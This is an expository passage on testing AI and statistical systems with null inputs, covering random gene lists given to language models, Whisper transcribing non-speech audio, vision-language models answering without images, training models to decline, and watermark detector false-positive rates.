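The placebos also flagged papers at different rates from the detector, and the size of the bias depends on that rate. Renault and colleagues' 0.30 is the average from randomly flagging 10%, 20% and 30% of papers, which gave 0.16, 0.31 and 0.44. The detector flags 14.7% of papers at its looser setting. When Kusumegi and colleagues flagged papers randomly at that rate, the detector's estimate was still higher than the placebo's by 0.119 (95% interval 0.068–0.169). At a stricter setting, where the detector flags 5.4% of papers, the difference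 was 0.183.

The two teams' figures agree more closely than their conclusions. Interpolating between Renault and colleagues' results gives about 0.23 for random flags at a 14.7% flag rate, so the placebo reproduces almost two thirds of the 0.36 rise at the looser setting and leaves 0.13 unexplained. Some of the 0.23 may be real effect that leaked into the placebo, since the formula gives a bias of only 0.16 at this flag rate. But the formula assumes Poisson output, and the bias is larger if authors' output varies more from month to month than a Poisson process would. Kusumegi and colleagues call the bias small relative to the association, which fits the stricter setting better than the looser one.

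Their stronger evidence comes from analyses that avoid the dating rule. In one, they identified adopters from papers posted in 2023 and compared those authors' output in the first halves of 2022 and 2024. Output rose by 17.3% at the looser setting and 25.1% at the stricter one. The same comparison on papers from before ChatGPT gave −0.9% and 0.0%. Like the food diaries, those earlier papers are a null because the effect could not yet have existed, so any adoption the labels indicate there must be false. The comparison of 2022 with 2024 has no non-adopters from the same years, so a general rise in submissions could explain some of the increase. A separate analysis matched new adopters to authors with the same output who had not yet adopted, and found a smaller rise of 0.068, or about 7%. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that language models caused any of these increases, because adopters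 may differ from non-adopters in other ways.

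## Language models asked what a random list of genes has in common

Many experiments in biology produce a list of genes, such as those that became more active after a drug treatment. Biologists then want to know what the genes have in common. The usual method, *enrichment analysis*, checks whether the list contains more genes with some known function than would be expected by chance. It relies on databases such as the Gene Ontology, where curators record which genes are involved in thousands of biological processes. A language model can attempt the same task using what it learned in training. Given a list of genes, it produces a name for their shared function, a short essay supporting that name, and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

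Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, asked five models from 2023 what the genes in a list have in common. They took the gene lists for 100 Gene Ontology terms, each with 3 to 100 genes, and made two altered versions of every list. One version drew half its genes from the term and half at random from all genes in the Gene Ontology. The other was entirely random. The prompt, printed in full in the study's preprint (Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues, 2024), described every list as a "system of interacting proteins". That was untrue of the random lists, but the prompt also included an instruction to answer "System of unrelated proteins", with a score of zero, if the model found no prominent process.

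GPT-4 gave zero confidence to 87% of the random lists and named a function for the other 13%. It rated 96% of the real lists at 0.82 or higher. The other four models were often confident about random lists, and Llama2 70b was not significantly less confident about them than about real lists. In the paper's worked example, Llama2 70b scored the real, half-random and random lists at 0.87 each.

Enrichment analysis did worse than GPT-4 on the random lists, finding at least one significant function in 27% of them. Hu and colleagues had limited the false discovery rate to 5%, and every significant function on a random list counts as a false discovery, so no more than about 5% of the lists should have produced one. *Natural language processing of gene descriptions for overrepresentation analysis with GeneTEA* (Boyle, Aquib and colleagues, 2025) reports even higher rates for two popular enrichment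 tools run on 110 random lists, using many databases at once. Boyle, Aquib and colleagues attribute such errors to tools that undercount the tests they run or compare the list with the wrong background set of genes.

GPT-4 also named a function for 45% of 300 gene clusters from real experiments. Dividing its 13% rate for random lists by 45% gives an upper limit of 29% on the share of those names that are false. The 13% comes from only 100 lists, so the true rate could be as high as 21%, which would raise the limit to 47%. Both limits assume that GPT-4 names a function as often for a random list as for an experimental cluster whose genes share no function.

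### Half-random lists and later models

A half-random list is a weakened positive control, not a null input, because half its genes share a function. The prompt specified a score that reflected the proportion of genes involved in the named process, so a good score should fall as random genes replace those that share the function. The null report rate doesn't measure this decline, so a model whose score stayed at its maximum until the last of those genes was replaced could have the same rate as one whose score fell steadily.

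In the worked example, GPT-4's score fell from 0.92 for the real list to 0.80 for the half-random one and 0 for the random one. Enrichment analysis found significant functions in nearly all the half-random lists. Detecting a function that half the genes share is not an error, although Hu and colleagues call enrichment analysis less conservative than GPT-4 because of this result.

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the share of random genes more finely in *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses*. They took 4,146 Gene Ontology lists of 15 to 500 genes and replaced the genes with random ones in steps of 5%, from none to all. They asked GPT-4o, a newer model than GPT-4, for up to five functions per list, using a modified version of the earlier prompt. Its average confidence was 0.75 for the real lists and 0.69 for the completely random ones.

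GPT-4o also hardly ever declined to answer. Five functions per list would total 20,730, and it gave at least 20,548 at every level of randomness. Even if the missing answers were concentrated in as few lists as possible, it named at least one function for at least 99% of the random lists.

| System | Study | Random lists | Lists given at least one function |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Hu and colleagues | 100 | 13% |
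| g:Profiler, Gene Ontology only | Hu and colleagues | 100 | 27% |
| g:Profiler, many databases | Boyle and colleagues | 110 | 46% |
| Enrichr, many databases | Boyle and colleagues | 110 | 69% |
| GeneTEA, terms from written gene descriptions | Boyle and colleagues, its developers | 110 | 1% |
| GPT-4o, asked for up to five functions | Tan and colleagues | 4,146 | at least 99% |

The difference between 13% and 99% probably comes more from the prompt than from the model, because asking for up to five functions encourages the model to name some. The two studies also used lists of different lengths, and nobody has separated the effects of prompt, model and list length. GPT-4's 87% applies to one model with one prompt, so a biologist who rewords the prompt can't rely on it. Stated confidence was also a poor guide for data-analysis agents.

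No published study seems to have given random gene lists to a model from 2025 or 2026. *Gene-R1*, a 2025 system for naming gene functions, has a benchmark of five datasets built from real gene sets. *Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models* (also published as *Benchmarking of signaling networks generated by large language models*) covers GPT 5.2, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.0, but on the related task of working out how the genes in a known network affect one another. A reviewer objected that the models were given only genes that belonged in the network, and wanted irrelevant genes added to test whether the models would leave them out.

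### What the random lists do not match

Hu and colleagues describe random lists that match the real ones in size, but do not mention matching how well studied the genes are, how many annotations they have or whether cells tend to activate them together. No study appears to have tested how these properties affect a language model's null report rate, so the argument here is an inference from how such lists come about.

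Genes on the random lists must have fewer annotations, on average, than genes on the real ones. A gene that curators have linked to 50 terms has 50 chances to appear on a real list, while a gene linked to one term has one. A random draw gives both genes the same chance, so random lists contain more obscure genes. GPT-4 may have declined to name a function for some random lists because it knew little about the genes, without noticing that they were unrelated.

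Experimental lists can also lean towards well-studied genes, since abundant proteins are easier to detect and study. A model can nearly always find something that connects such genes. Boyle and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 200,000 dementia abstracts, which found that over 90% of the pathways in a standard database had each been linked to Alzheimer's disease by at least five studies. A random list of well-studied genes would therefore be a harder test than a random list of obscure ones. One way to build such lists is to pool the genes from all the real lists and randomly redistribute them into lists of the original sizes, so that each gene appears as often as before.

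Experimental lists also contain families of related genes. One 16-gene cluster that GPT-4 named includes KLHL2, KLHL3, KLHL12, KLHL22 and KLHL25, as well as WNK1, WNK2, WNK3 and WNK4. A random draw would almost never include so many genes from the same families, so a model could distinguish many random lists from real ones by the gene names alone. Families can also make enrichment results misleading. The most significant result for this cluster was "negative regulation of pancreatic juice secretion", because the cluster happened to include three of the five genes with that annotation. Hu and colleagues consider the function unrelated to the cluster.

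Many experiments can select only from a limited pool of genes. *Brieflow* (Di Bernardo, Kern and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to name the processes behind gene clusters from a screen of 5,072 genes that affect how well cells grow and survive. Suppose that 400 of those genes, and no others in the genome, help to make proteins. A random list of 20 genes would include three or more of the 400 about 1% of the time if drawn from a genome of 18,000, but about 20% of the time if drawn from the 5,072. A model that names protein production whenever a list includes three or more of these genes would therefore appear to make far fewer false reports on lists drawn from the whole genome than on lists drawn from the 5,072, which match this screen better.

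Faulty measurements can also put genes on a list together. Boyle and colleagues compared gene activity in sun-exposed and sun-protected skin and found 38 genes that were more active in the exposed samples. They then imitated a common processing error by multiplying the activity of all mitochondrial genes in the protected samples by five before standardising the data. This made the other genes in those samples look less active, and the list grew to 252 genes. The two popular enrichment tools found skin-related functions in the original list, but their top results for the longer list included functions related to lung and muscle.

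If an artefact produces a list in which 20 genes really are muscle genes, a model that names muscle function has described the list correctly, even though the experiment has revealed nothing about muscle. Random lists can measure how often a model finds a common function where there is none, but not how often it gives a biological explanation for a list produced by an artefact.

A random list can even share a function by chance, particularly if it is short and the function is broad. If 30% of all genes take part in some process, at least three genes in a random list of five will do so 16% of the time. When the target structure is a function that most of the listed genes have, such a list is a contaminated null, and some of GPT-4's 13% may have been correct answers. When the target is more sharing than chance would produce, the list is a proper null and the answer is a false report. (Both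 teams use "contamination" in the opposite sense, for random genes mixed into a real list.)

Matching how genes are active together is harder, because genes that cells switch on together often share a function, so a null that preserves this property may contain the structure being tested for. The random brain maps that Fulcher and colleagues used could avoid this problem. Genes whose activity follows a random map may be active together and even share a function, but that function cannot explain the map. Lists of this kind produced many false results in enrichment analysis, and a tester could give them to a language model with a description of the supposed experiment.

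### A statistical test of the proposed function

Tan and colleagues keep the language model as a source of ideas but replace its stated confidence with a test. The test compares written descriptions of genes with a description of the proposed function:

1. Retrieve sentences about each gene from research papers and have GPT-4o summarise up to 40 of them in a paragraph.
2. Convert each paragraph into an *embedding*, a list of 3,072 numbers, with a model that gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. Do the same for the name and description of the proposed function.
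3. Calculate the similarity between the function's embedding and that of every gene.
4. Test whether the genes on the list tend to have higher similarities than the genes outside it.

The null hypothesis is that listed genes are no closer to the function than other genes are. The last step uses a Mann–Whitney test, which depends only on how the similarities rank. A function counts as supported if *p* is below 0.05 and the effect size, Cliff's delta, is at least 0.147. Cliff's delta is

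*δ* = P(listed gene is closer) − P(other gene is closer),

for a randomly chosen pair of one listed gene and one other gene. At *δ* = 0.147, the listed gene is closer in about 57% of pairs.

On the lists with varying shares of random genes, the test responded far more strongly than GPT-4o's confidence did.

| Random genes in the list | Proposed functions that passed the test | Average stated confidence |
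|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.2% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 43.2% | not stated |
| 100% | 6.4% | 0.69 |

One of the real lists came from a term for organising the receiving side of a synapse. GPT-4o proposed "Synapse Formation and Plasticity" with a confidence of 0.85, which the test strongly supported, and "Gene Expression Regulation and Protein Modification" with a confidence of 0.60, which failed the test. When given a list of only random genes instead, GPT-4o still proposed five functions, with confidences from 0.50 to 0.70, and none passed.

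The 6.4% rate is per proposed function, but a biologist who submits one list gets up to five proposed functions. If the five results were independent, a random list would have a 28% chance of at least one supported function. Tan and colleagues did not correct for multiple tests because they wanted to compare overall trends.

Even per function, 6.4% is too high, because overall fewer than 5% of functions should meet both criteria by chance. For a function fixed in advance and a random list of *n* genes, *δ* has a standard deviation of about 1/√(3*n*). In a list of 100 genes, *δ* should reach 0.147 by chance only about 0.5% of the time. In lists shorter than about 42 genes, the *p*-value is the stricter criterion, and 5% of functions should meet it.

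The most likely reason for the excess is that GPT-4o read the list before proposing the functions. If a random list includes three immune genes, the model may propose an immune function. The listed genes then test as unusually close to that function because, unlike the genes outside the list, they influenced the choice. Tuning a forecast on the real time series before comparing it with surrogates causes the same problem. Showing the model half of the genes and testing its proposals on the other half would avoid this, but the test would be weaker.

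On real data, Tan and colleagues tried the method on 20 genes whose activity changed when breast cancer cells received the drug NECA. Enrichment analysis had found nothing significant. GPT-4o proposed five functions with confidences between 0.60 and 0.75, too close to choose between them. The test gave cell adhesion a *p*-value of 0.00024, two other functions 0.017 and 0.024, and the last two 0.15 and 0.53. A simple correction that limits the chance of any false positive among the five to 5% would require *p* to be below 0.01, and only cell adhesion would pass.

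These *p*-values also assume that the 20 genes are independent, but genes on an experimental list seldom are. The five KLHL genes in the earlier cluster probably have similar descriptions, so if one is close to a proposed function, the others will be too. The test counts them as five separate pieces of evidence, which makes the *p*-value too small. Random lists rarely contain such families, so the 6.4% doesn't include this error. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that resampling could handle the dependence better, but found it impractical for thousands of lists. It would be much less work for a biologist with a single list, though the resampled lists would need to contain gene families too.

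## Speech and image models given nothing to hear or see

A random list of genes may share a function by chance, so a tester can't always be sure that the function a model names is wrong. Speech recognition allows a clearer test. The correct transcript of a recording without speech is empty, so any words the model outputs are a false report.

Most published tests use Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022 and that is still widely used. Its encoder converts the audio into numbers, and its decoder uses those numbers to write the transcript one token at a time, much as a language model writes text. The decoder tends to produce fluent sentences even when the audio carries little information. Whisper also estimates the probability that a segment contains no speech, and its standard software can discard the text when this probability is high.

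In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 audio files without speech. About 84% of the files came from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips, and most of the rest from three other sound libraries. The researchers added 9,301 files of silence and artificial noise. Whisper produced text containing letters or numbers for 40.3% of the files.

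"Thank you" made up 24.8% of the false transcripts and "thanks for watching" 10.3%. Others included credits for nonexistent subtitles. Barański and colleagues attribute these phrases to Whisper's training on video captions. They built a filter that deletes the recurring phrases but keeps "thank you" because people often say it.

The type of sound made a moderate difference. On 8,272 ten-second clips, the share for which Whisper wrote text ranged from 31.4% for background and environmental sounds to 48.9% for sounds with an ambiguous source. Duration seemed to matter more. The researchers cut or repeated 200 files to fixed lengths, and Whisper wrote text for 52.1% of them at one second, 11.6% at ten seconds, 27.4% at 20 and 62.3% at 30. The same sound usually produced different text at different lengths. But the 200 files were not typical, since Whisper wrote text for 70.5% of them at their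 original lengths. The 11.6% rate at ten seconds is also far below the rate of about 41% for the 8,272 clips of the same length. The experiment is good evidence that duration matters, but not of the rate to expect at any given length.

In ordinary recordings, stretches without speech come before, after and between stretches of speech. To match this more closely, Barański and colleagues took 80 short recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before or after the speech. They found false text in 0.3% of the transcripts when the added sounds lasted one second and in 44.5% when they lasted 30 seconds. These figures may be too low, because they counted only repeated text and phrases on their list.

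### Why one model has many null report rates

In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested several versions of Whisper on 1,810 clips without speech. The table compares large-v3 with a version that the company Mesolitica trained further on Malaysian speech and on non-speech audio.

| Null input | Clips | Large-v3, any output | Large-v3, words | Malaysian version, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
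| Room tone | 42 | 100% | 61.9% | 16.7% |
| Music | 600 | 100% | 97.0% | 31.0% |
| Other sounds | 1,168 | 100% | 89.9% | 9.3% |

The overall rate depends on the mix. If a share *w*ₖ of the null inputs is of type *k*, and the system reports speech in a share *f*ₖ of that type, then

null report rate = Σₖ *w*ₖ*f*ₖ.

Large-v3's rate across all 1,810 clips is 92%, mainly because so few of them are room tone. Its rates for each clip type imply an overall rate of 65% for a call centre whose gaps are 90% room tone and 10% music, and 93% for a video archive with the opposite mix. The ranking of clip types also depends on the model, since large-v3 does best on room tone and the Malaysian version does best on other sounds.

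The first column of percentages shows that the rate also depends on what counts as a false report. Large-v3 returned something for every clip, but sometimes only a full stop, and Barański and colleagues did not count punctuation.

Software settings can change the rate just as much. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, ran large-v3 with its default no-speech filter on three sound libraries. It produced text for 44.25% of clips from ESC-50, 76.08% from UrbanSound8K and 21.35% from FSD50K. Zolkepli's "other sounds" also came from FSD50K, and large-v3 wrote words on 89.9% of them. The filter is the likeliest reason for the gap, because a model that returns something for every clip can't have had a working one. (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala print the same 21.35% for a smaller version of Whisper, so one of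 the two figures may be a copying error.)

Rates measured on small groups of clips are less certain. Zolkepli's room-tone group has only 42 clips, so a different result on one clip would change the rate by 2.4 percentage points. The clips are also closely related, because Zolkepli made them by combining six noise levels with seven durations.

### Checking clips for stray voices

A clip with a voice in the background is a contaminated null, because Whisper may transcribe the voice correctly. Barański and colleagues used the libraries' tags to remove every file that might include speech, singing or other human voices. They also removed all music, because the tags did not reliably separate songs from instrumental pieces. Zolkepli kept music from a source that does not record whether a track has vocals, so some of the words in the music row may be real lyrics. The other sounds in that test are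 less likely to be contaminated, because people had checked their labels.

Some researchers use a voice activity detector, a program that marks where a recording contains speech. Zolkepli searched real recordings for clips in which large-v3 wrote words although the detector had found no voice, or in which large-v3 repeated itself at length. On 4,421 collected clips with no detected voice, large-v3 wrote words 99.9% of the time. That figure is not a null report rate, because the search selected clips for this failure. The search also favours contaminated clips, because it mistakes a correct transcription for a failure when the detector misses a faint voice that Whisper picks up.

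The search kept 54.7% of 8,000 AudioSet clips, but only 0.05% of 8,000 clips of parliamentary speeches. Most speech collections consist of recordings already trimmed to the parts where someone is talking, so they contain few null inputs and make the problem look rare.

Newer models that accept audio and reply in sentences can state that there is no speech. In a comparison in *MECAT* (2025) on two clips without speech, Gemini-2.5-Pro reported no speech in either, while Baichuan-Audio-Instruct described a speaker in both. Two clips are too few to estimate a rate, but *HalluAudio* (2026) describes many such models writing fluent transcripts of a segment with no intelligible speech. This is a weaker condition than no speech, because such a segment could still contain a muffled voice.

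### Answering without an image

A vision-language model takes an image and a question about it. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models from 2025 on six benchmarks with the images and video frames removed. The models were GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro. On average, they kept 70–80% of their original accuracy.

This accuracy differs from a null report rate, which measures how often a model falsely claims to have seen something. For most of the benchmarks, the prompt required the model to choose exactly one option, so it had to guess. A correct guess reveals a flaw in the benchmark, because the question was meant to be unanswerable without the image. But a model can guess correctly without claiming to have seen anything, or describe an image that isn't there and get the answer wrong.

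Models keep some of their accuracy without images by chance. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images with five options per question, GPT-5.1 answered 44% correctly without images and 61.5% with them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 20%, about a third of GPT-5.1's accuracy with images. Gemini-3-Pro kept only 47% of its accuracy on the same test.

The rest can come from clues in the wording. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model that could not process images on 100,000 questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from that benchmark, it beat all the vision-language models they compared and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

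One proposed way to clean a benchmark is to delete every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without its image. For three benchmarks and three models, this left about a quarter of the questions. Lucky guesses account for many of the deletions. If three models each guessed at random among five options, the rule would delete about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³).

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, made a similar count with five models and compared it with chance. Without the image, at least one model was right on 61% of multiple-choice questions. If all five had guessed at random, the figure would have been 70%. One of the models often returned nothing, which lowered the count. On open-ended questions, where guessing helps much less, at least one model was right on 17.5%.

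Asadi and colleagues measured false reports by writing 200 open-ended questions about images, such as what number a licence plate shows, and sending them to models without the images. On average, the models answered confidently, as though they could see an image, more than 60% of the time. Gemini-3-Pro gave a specific Texas plate number. When asked the same question about the tissue on a slide that was not attached, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

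A second model scored these answers by checking only whether a response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. A confident guess that described nothing would therefore also have counted as a false report. This is a small problem for questions like these, which ask for details of a particular picture, but it would be a larger one for general-knowledge questions.

Asadi and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 became less accurate in most categories when the prompt stated that the image was missing and asked for a guess. They take this as a sign that the model works differently when it assumes an image is present. But the new prompt also asked the model to explain its answer, so the prompts differed in more than one way.

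Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mirage Probes* that two processes produce such answers. The model either answers from patterns in the text or forms an internal representation of an image that does not exist. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to recognise answers that changed little when the image was removed. The classifiers did best on radiology questions that contain few textual clues. This fits their proposal but doesn't establish it, and they leave a causal test to later work. If they are right, removing clues from the questions would reduce correct guesses without stopping the false reports.

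### Missing, blank and mismatched images

When the image is left out, a model may be able to tell from the format of its input that something is missing. A blank image preserves the format, but the model can identify it from the pixels alone. A real image of the right kind, such as a chest X-ray of a different patient, shares nearly all its surface statistics with the correct one, so the model can recognise it as wrong only by comparing it with the question.

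Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* that the choice of null can decide whether two models seem to differ. They asked 400 medical questions with the real image, with a plain grey one and with none. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 56.5% correctly with the real image, 43.5% with the grey one and 34.5% with none. A version with further training on medical images scored 58.8%, 46.3% and 54.8%. Removing the image lowers the first model's score by 22 percentage points and the second's by only 4, which suggests that the second hardly uses images. But replacing the image with the grey one lowers their scores by 13 and 12.5 points, which suggests that they depend on images about equally.

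*Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) averages results from 21 combinations of model and dataset.

| Input | Accuracy | Stated "yes" | Confidence | Same answer as with the real image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 76.2% | 48.7% | 87.1% | – |
| No image | 54.4% | 49.6% | 79.0% | 60.4% |
| Black image | 54.0% | 30.4% | 79.4% | 57.3% |
| Random image | 56.0% | 29.4% | 90.1% | 61.9% |

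The three nulls give almost the same accuracy but different answers. Where "yes" means that the model reports a finding, the black image would give a much lower null report rate than the missing one. Confidence was higher with a random image than with the real one, so a user could not rely on confidence to spot a mix-up. The paper treats the last column as a sign that models keep many of their original decisions, but unrelated yes-or-no answers would agree about half the time, and the agreement is only about 7 to 12 points above that.

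A mismatched image is the null that best matches a real input, but it is also the easiest to contaminate. Another patient's X-ray may well support an answer to a question about pneumonia, and a model cannot detect that it comes from the wrong patient. The image is a null only if it does not show what the question is about. Ahmed and colleagues checked 3,000 mismatched pairs for this problem and found two likely cases. Their annotators still found such inputs hard to score, with two annotators disagreeing about the response on 46 of 140 inputs with a mismatched image from the same domain, compared with 13 of 140 with a blank one.

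Editing the correct image gives an even closer match. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) describes a test that removes the lesion a question asks about and leaves the rest of the scan. A model might answer "absent" more often only because of a general shift toward that answer, so the test includes a control edit that leaves the lesion intact, where "absent" would be wrong.

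Published rates can also have different denominators. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) divides the number of null inputs a system accepts by the total number of inputs, including valid ones. Three quarters of its inputs are null, so a system that accepts everything scores 75%. Multiplying its figures by 4/3 gives the null report rate.

### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues trace false answers to the way vision-language models learn. Standard training rewards a model for giving the dataset's answer *A* to a question *Q* about an image *V*. They show that the best model that ignores the image has a higher average loss than the best model that uses it, by

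*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*),

where *H* measures uncertainty about the answer. The difference is the information that the image adds once the question is known. For example, if 95% of the answers to a certain kind of yes-or-no question are "no", the image can add at most 0.29 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if the answers are evenly split. A model then loses little by ignoring the image. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so nothing in training discourages a model from answering questions about them.

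They therefore added such images. They paired each of 3,000 questions, drawn from ten domains including chest X-rays, documents and video frames, with four images: the correct one, an all-black one, a wrong one from the same domain and a wrong one from another domain. The model had to give the usual answer for the correct image and decline to answer for the other three. An earlier training stage had taught it to match questions with images.

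The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 new questions, averaged over four training runs. A language model scored the responses using a caption of the image shown.

| Image | Outcome counted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | False answer | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, other domain | False answer | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same domain | False answer | 37.5% | 24.4% |
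| Correct | Refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

False answers on blank images almost disappeared, but about two thirds of those on wrong images from the same domain remained. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten models in 15 runs. In every run, the remaining false answers were rarest on blank images and most common on wrong images from the same domain.

Before training, the blank image produced the most false answers, partly because of how responses were scored. A response to a wrong image did not count as false if it described what that image showed, but a blank image has nothing to describe. The scoring model also counted too many responses as false. In one run, the overall rate of false responses fell from 39.4% before training to 11.8% after according to human labels, and from 44.8% to 13.9% according to the scoring model, so the improvement does not depend on the scoring model's errors.

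Ahmed and colleagues then repeated the main training stage with some kinds of image left out, and tested each version on 500 questions.

| Images in training | False answers, blank | False answers, wrong (same domain) | False answers, wrong (other domain) | Refusals, correct image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Correct only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
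| Correct and blank | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Correct and both wrong kinds | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| All four | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

The third row shows why testing with blank images alone is not enough. That model gave no false answers on 500 blank images and never refused to answer when shown the correct image, so it would pass both a null test and a positive control. But when shown the wrong image, it still answered more than nine in ten questions. It had learned to recognise blank images rather than to check whether an image supports the question, much as some protein-scoring programs learn to recognise decoys. A tester can guard against this by including a kind of null input that the developers did not use in training.

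The full method carried over to some new material. On MMStar, a benchmark whose null inputs Ahmed and colleagues built in a different way, it cut false answers from 38.0% to 5.2% and hardly changed accuracy. These inputs were still blank or mismatched images, however. Training the model to refuse unanswerable questions about correct images was much less effective, and the model still gave false answers on 77.3% of the null inputs.

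Across the four runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the refusal rate on correct images ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%, and the runs with the fewest false answers had the most refusals. In one run on another model, InternVL3-8B, false answers fell to 2.9%, but the model refused 44.3% of the correct images.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common null inputs are. If 10 in 1,000 requests arrived with a wrong image from the same domain, then at the average rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training would prevent about one false answer and add about 120 refusals of valid requests. If 500 did, it would prevent about 65 false answers and add about 60 refusals. Blank images hardly affect this choice, because a simple program can detect an all-black image without retraining the model.

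Speech recognisers show a similar pattern. Zolkepli fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 on clips with speech and on clips without speech that were paired with empty transcripts. The best version wrote words on 1 of the 42 room-tone clips, down from 26. It still wrote words on 47.8% of the real recordings in which the detector had found no voice, down from 99.9%, although its training had included other recordings collected in the same way. Even that drop overstates the improvement, because the search had chosen these clips for the original model's failures on them, so almost any change to the model would have lowered the rate.

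Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's suppression method generalized better to new sounds. Without changing Whisper's weights, they removed a component of its internal activations as it ran. This component separated ESC-50 clips on which Whisper wrote text from those on which it did not. On UrbanSound8K, which they had not used to develop the method, the share of clips with text fell from 76.08% to 0.87%. But the altered model also rejected 9.69% of the genuine speech recordings they used to choose its settings. A milder version, applied only when Whisper's output already suggested that there was no speech, rejected 1.85% of those recordings and left text on 2.74% of the UrbanSound8K clips.

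Whisper's false transcripts come from a limited set of phrases. To keep the model from missing those phrases when they are really spoken, Zolkepli generated 22,845 clips of them with a speech synthesiser and added the clips to the training data with correct transcripts. This gave the model examples in which "thanks for watching" was the correct transcript. The quietest version trained without these clips wrote words on 7.1% of the real recordings without a detected voice, but it recovered 29.2% of phrases that were really spoken, compared with 69.8% for the original model. The best version trained with them recovered 82.7%. The Malaysian version, which had much lower null report rates than the original large-v3 on all three types of clip, recovered 41.1%.

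## Watermark detectors: random tokens compared with human text

For a few systems, theory predicts the null report rate, and null inputs then test the prediction. Nobody could have calculated in advance how often Whisper would write words for a clip of room tone, but the rate can be calculated for a text watermark detector. A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model leaves in its output so that software can recognise it later.

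*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced a design that many later watermarks build on. Before the model writes each token, a secret key and the preceding token determine a random split of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The model adds a constant to the scores of the green tokens, so it picks them more often when several words would do. When only one word fits, as with "Obama" after "Barack", the constant makes little difference. A detector with the key needs only the text to reproduce every split and count the green tokens.

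Suppose the green list holds a share *γ* of the vocabulary. Someone who writes without the key should land on a green token with probability *γ* each time. If the tokens are independent, each adds *γ* to the expected count and *γ*(1 − *γ*) to its variance. For *T* tokens, the expected count is *γT* and the standard deviation is √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)). The *z-score* measures how many standard deviations the actual count *G* lies above the expected one:

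*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*)).

On text without a watermark, *z* should have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and in long texts it should follow a bell curve. The threshold then determines the null report rate, which is 2.28% for *z* > 2 and about 0.003% for *z* > 4.

With 200 tokens and *γ* = 0.5, for example, an unwatermarked text should have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07. It exceeds *z* = 4 only if at least 129 are green. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' tests, watermarked texts of this length, which serve as positive controls, averaged 159.5 green tokens, a *z* of about 8.4, and 98.4% of them exceeded *z* = 4.

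Small errors in the predicted false positive rate matter when few texts are watermarked. If 1% of student essays carry a watermark, a false positive rate of 0.003% means that about 0.3% of the essays this detector flags have no watermark. At a rate of 1%, about half of the flagged essays have none.

### Random tokens and natural text

Arabi, Weinberger and colleagues (2026), in *TANGO*, tested the prediction with two kinds of null input. Their watermark is for diffusion language models, which fill in tokens in no fixed order, so the preceding token may not exist yet when the model chooses a token. The key instead sorts the whole vocabulary once into three equal classes, numbered 0, 1 and 2. The model favours tokens whose class number, added to that of a token two places away, gives a multiple of three. Without a watermark, one pair in three should add up to a multiple of three by chance,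 so the detector applies the formula above to pairs with *γ* = 1/3.

The first null input was a string of tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. The second was natural text from C4, a collection of web pages. LLaDA and Dream are diffusion models with different vocabularies, so the same text gets different classes.

| Model | Null input | Texts | Mean *z* | Standard deviation | Texts with *z* > 4 |
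|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | Random tokens | 500 | −0.07 | 0.99 | 0 |
| LLaDA | Natural text | 500 | −0.46 | 1.08 | 0 |
| Dream | Random tokens | 300 | 0.02 | 1.04 | 0 |
| Dream | Natural text | 300 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 3 |

Random tokens score as the theory predicts because they satisfy its assumptions by construction. Natural text breaks two of them. The classes contain equal numbers of tokens, but some tokens are much more common than others, so with LLaDA's vocabulary the three classes make up 32%, 29% and 39% of natural text. That imbalance alone would lower the share of pairs that fit the rule from 33.3% to 32.9%. Arabi and colleagues measured 31.9% on 2,000 web texts, so most of the shortfall comes from correlation between nearby tokens. TANGO assigns classes partly by meaning, so that replacing a word with a synonym often preserves the watermark, and words that occur close together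 tend to have related meanings.

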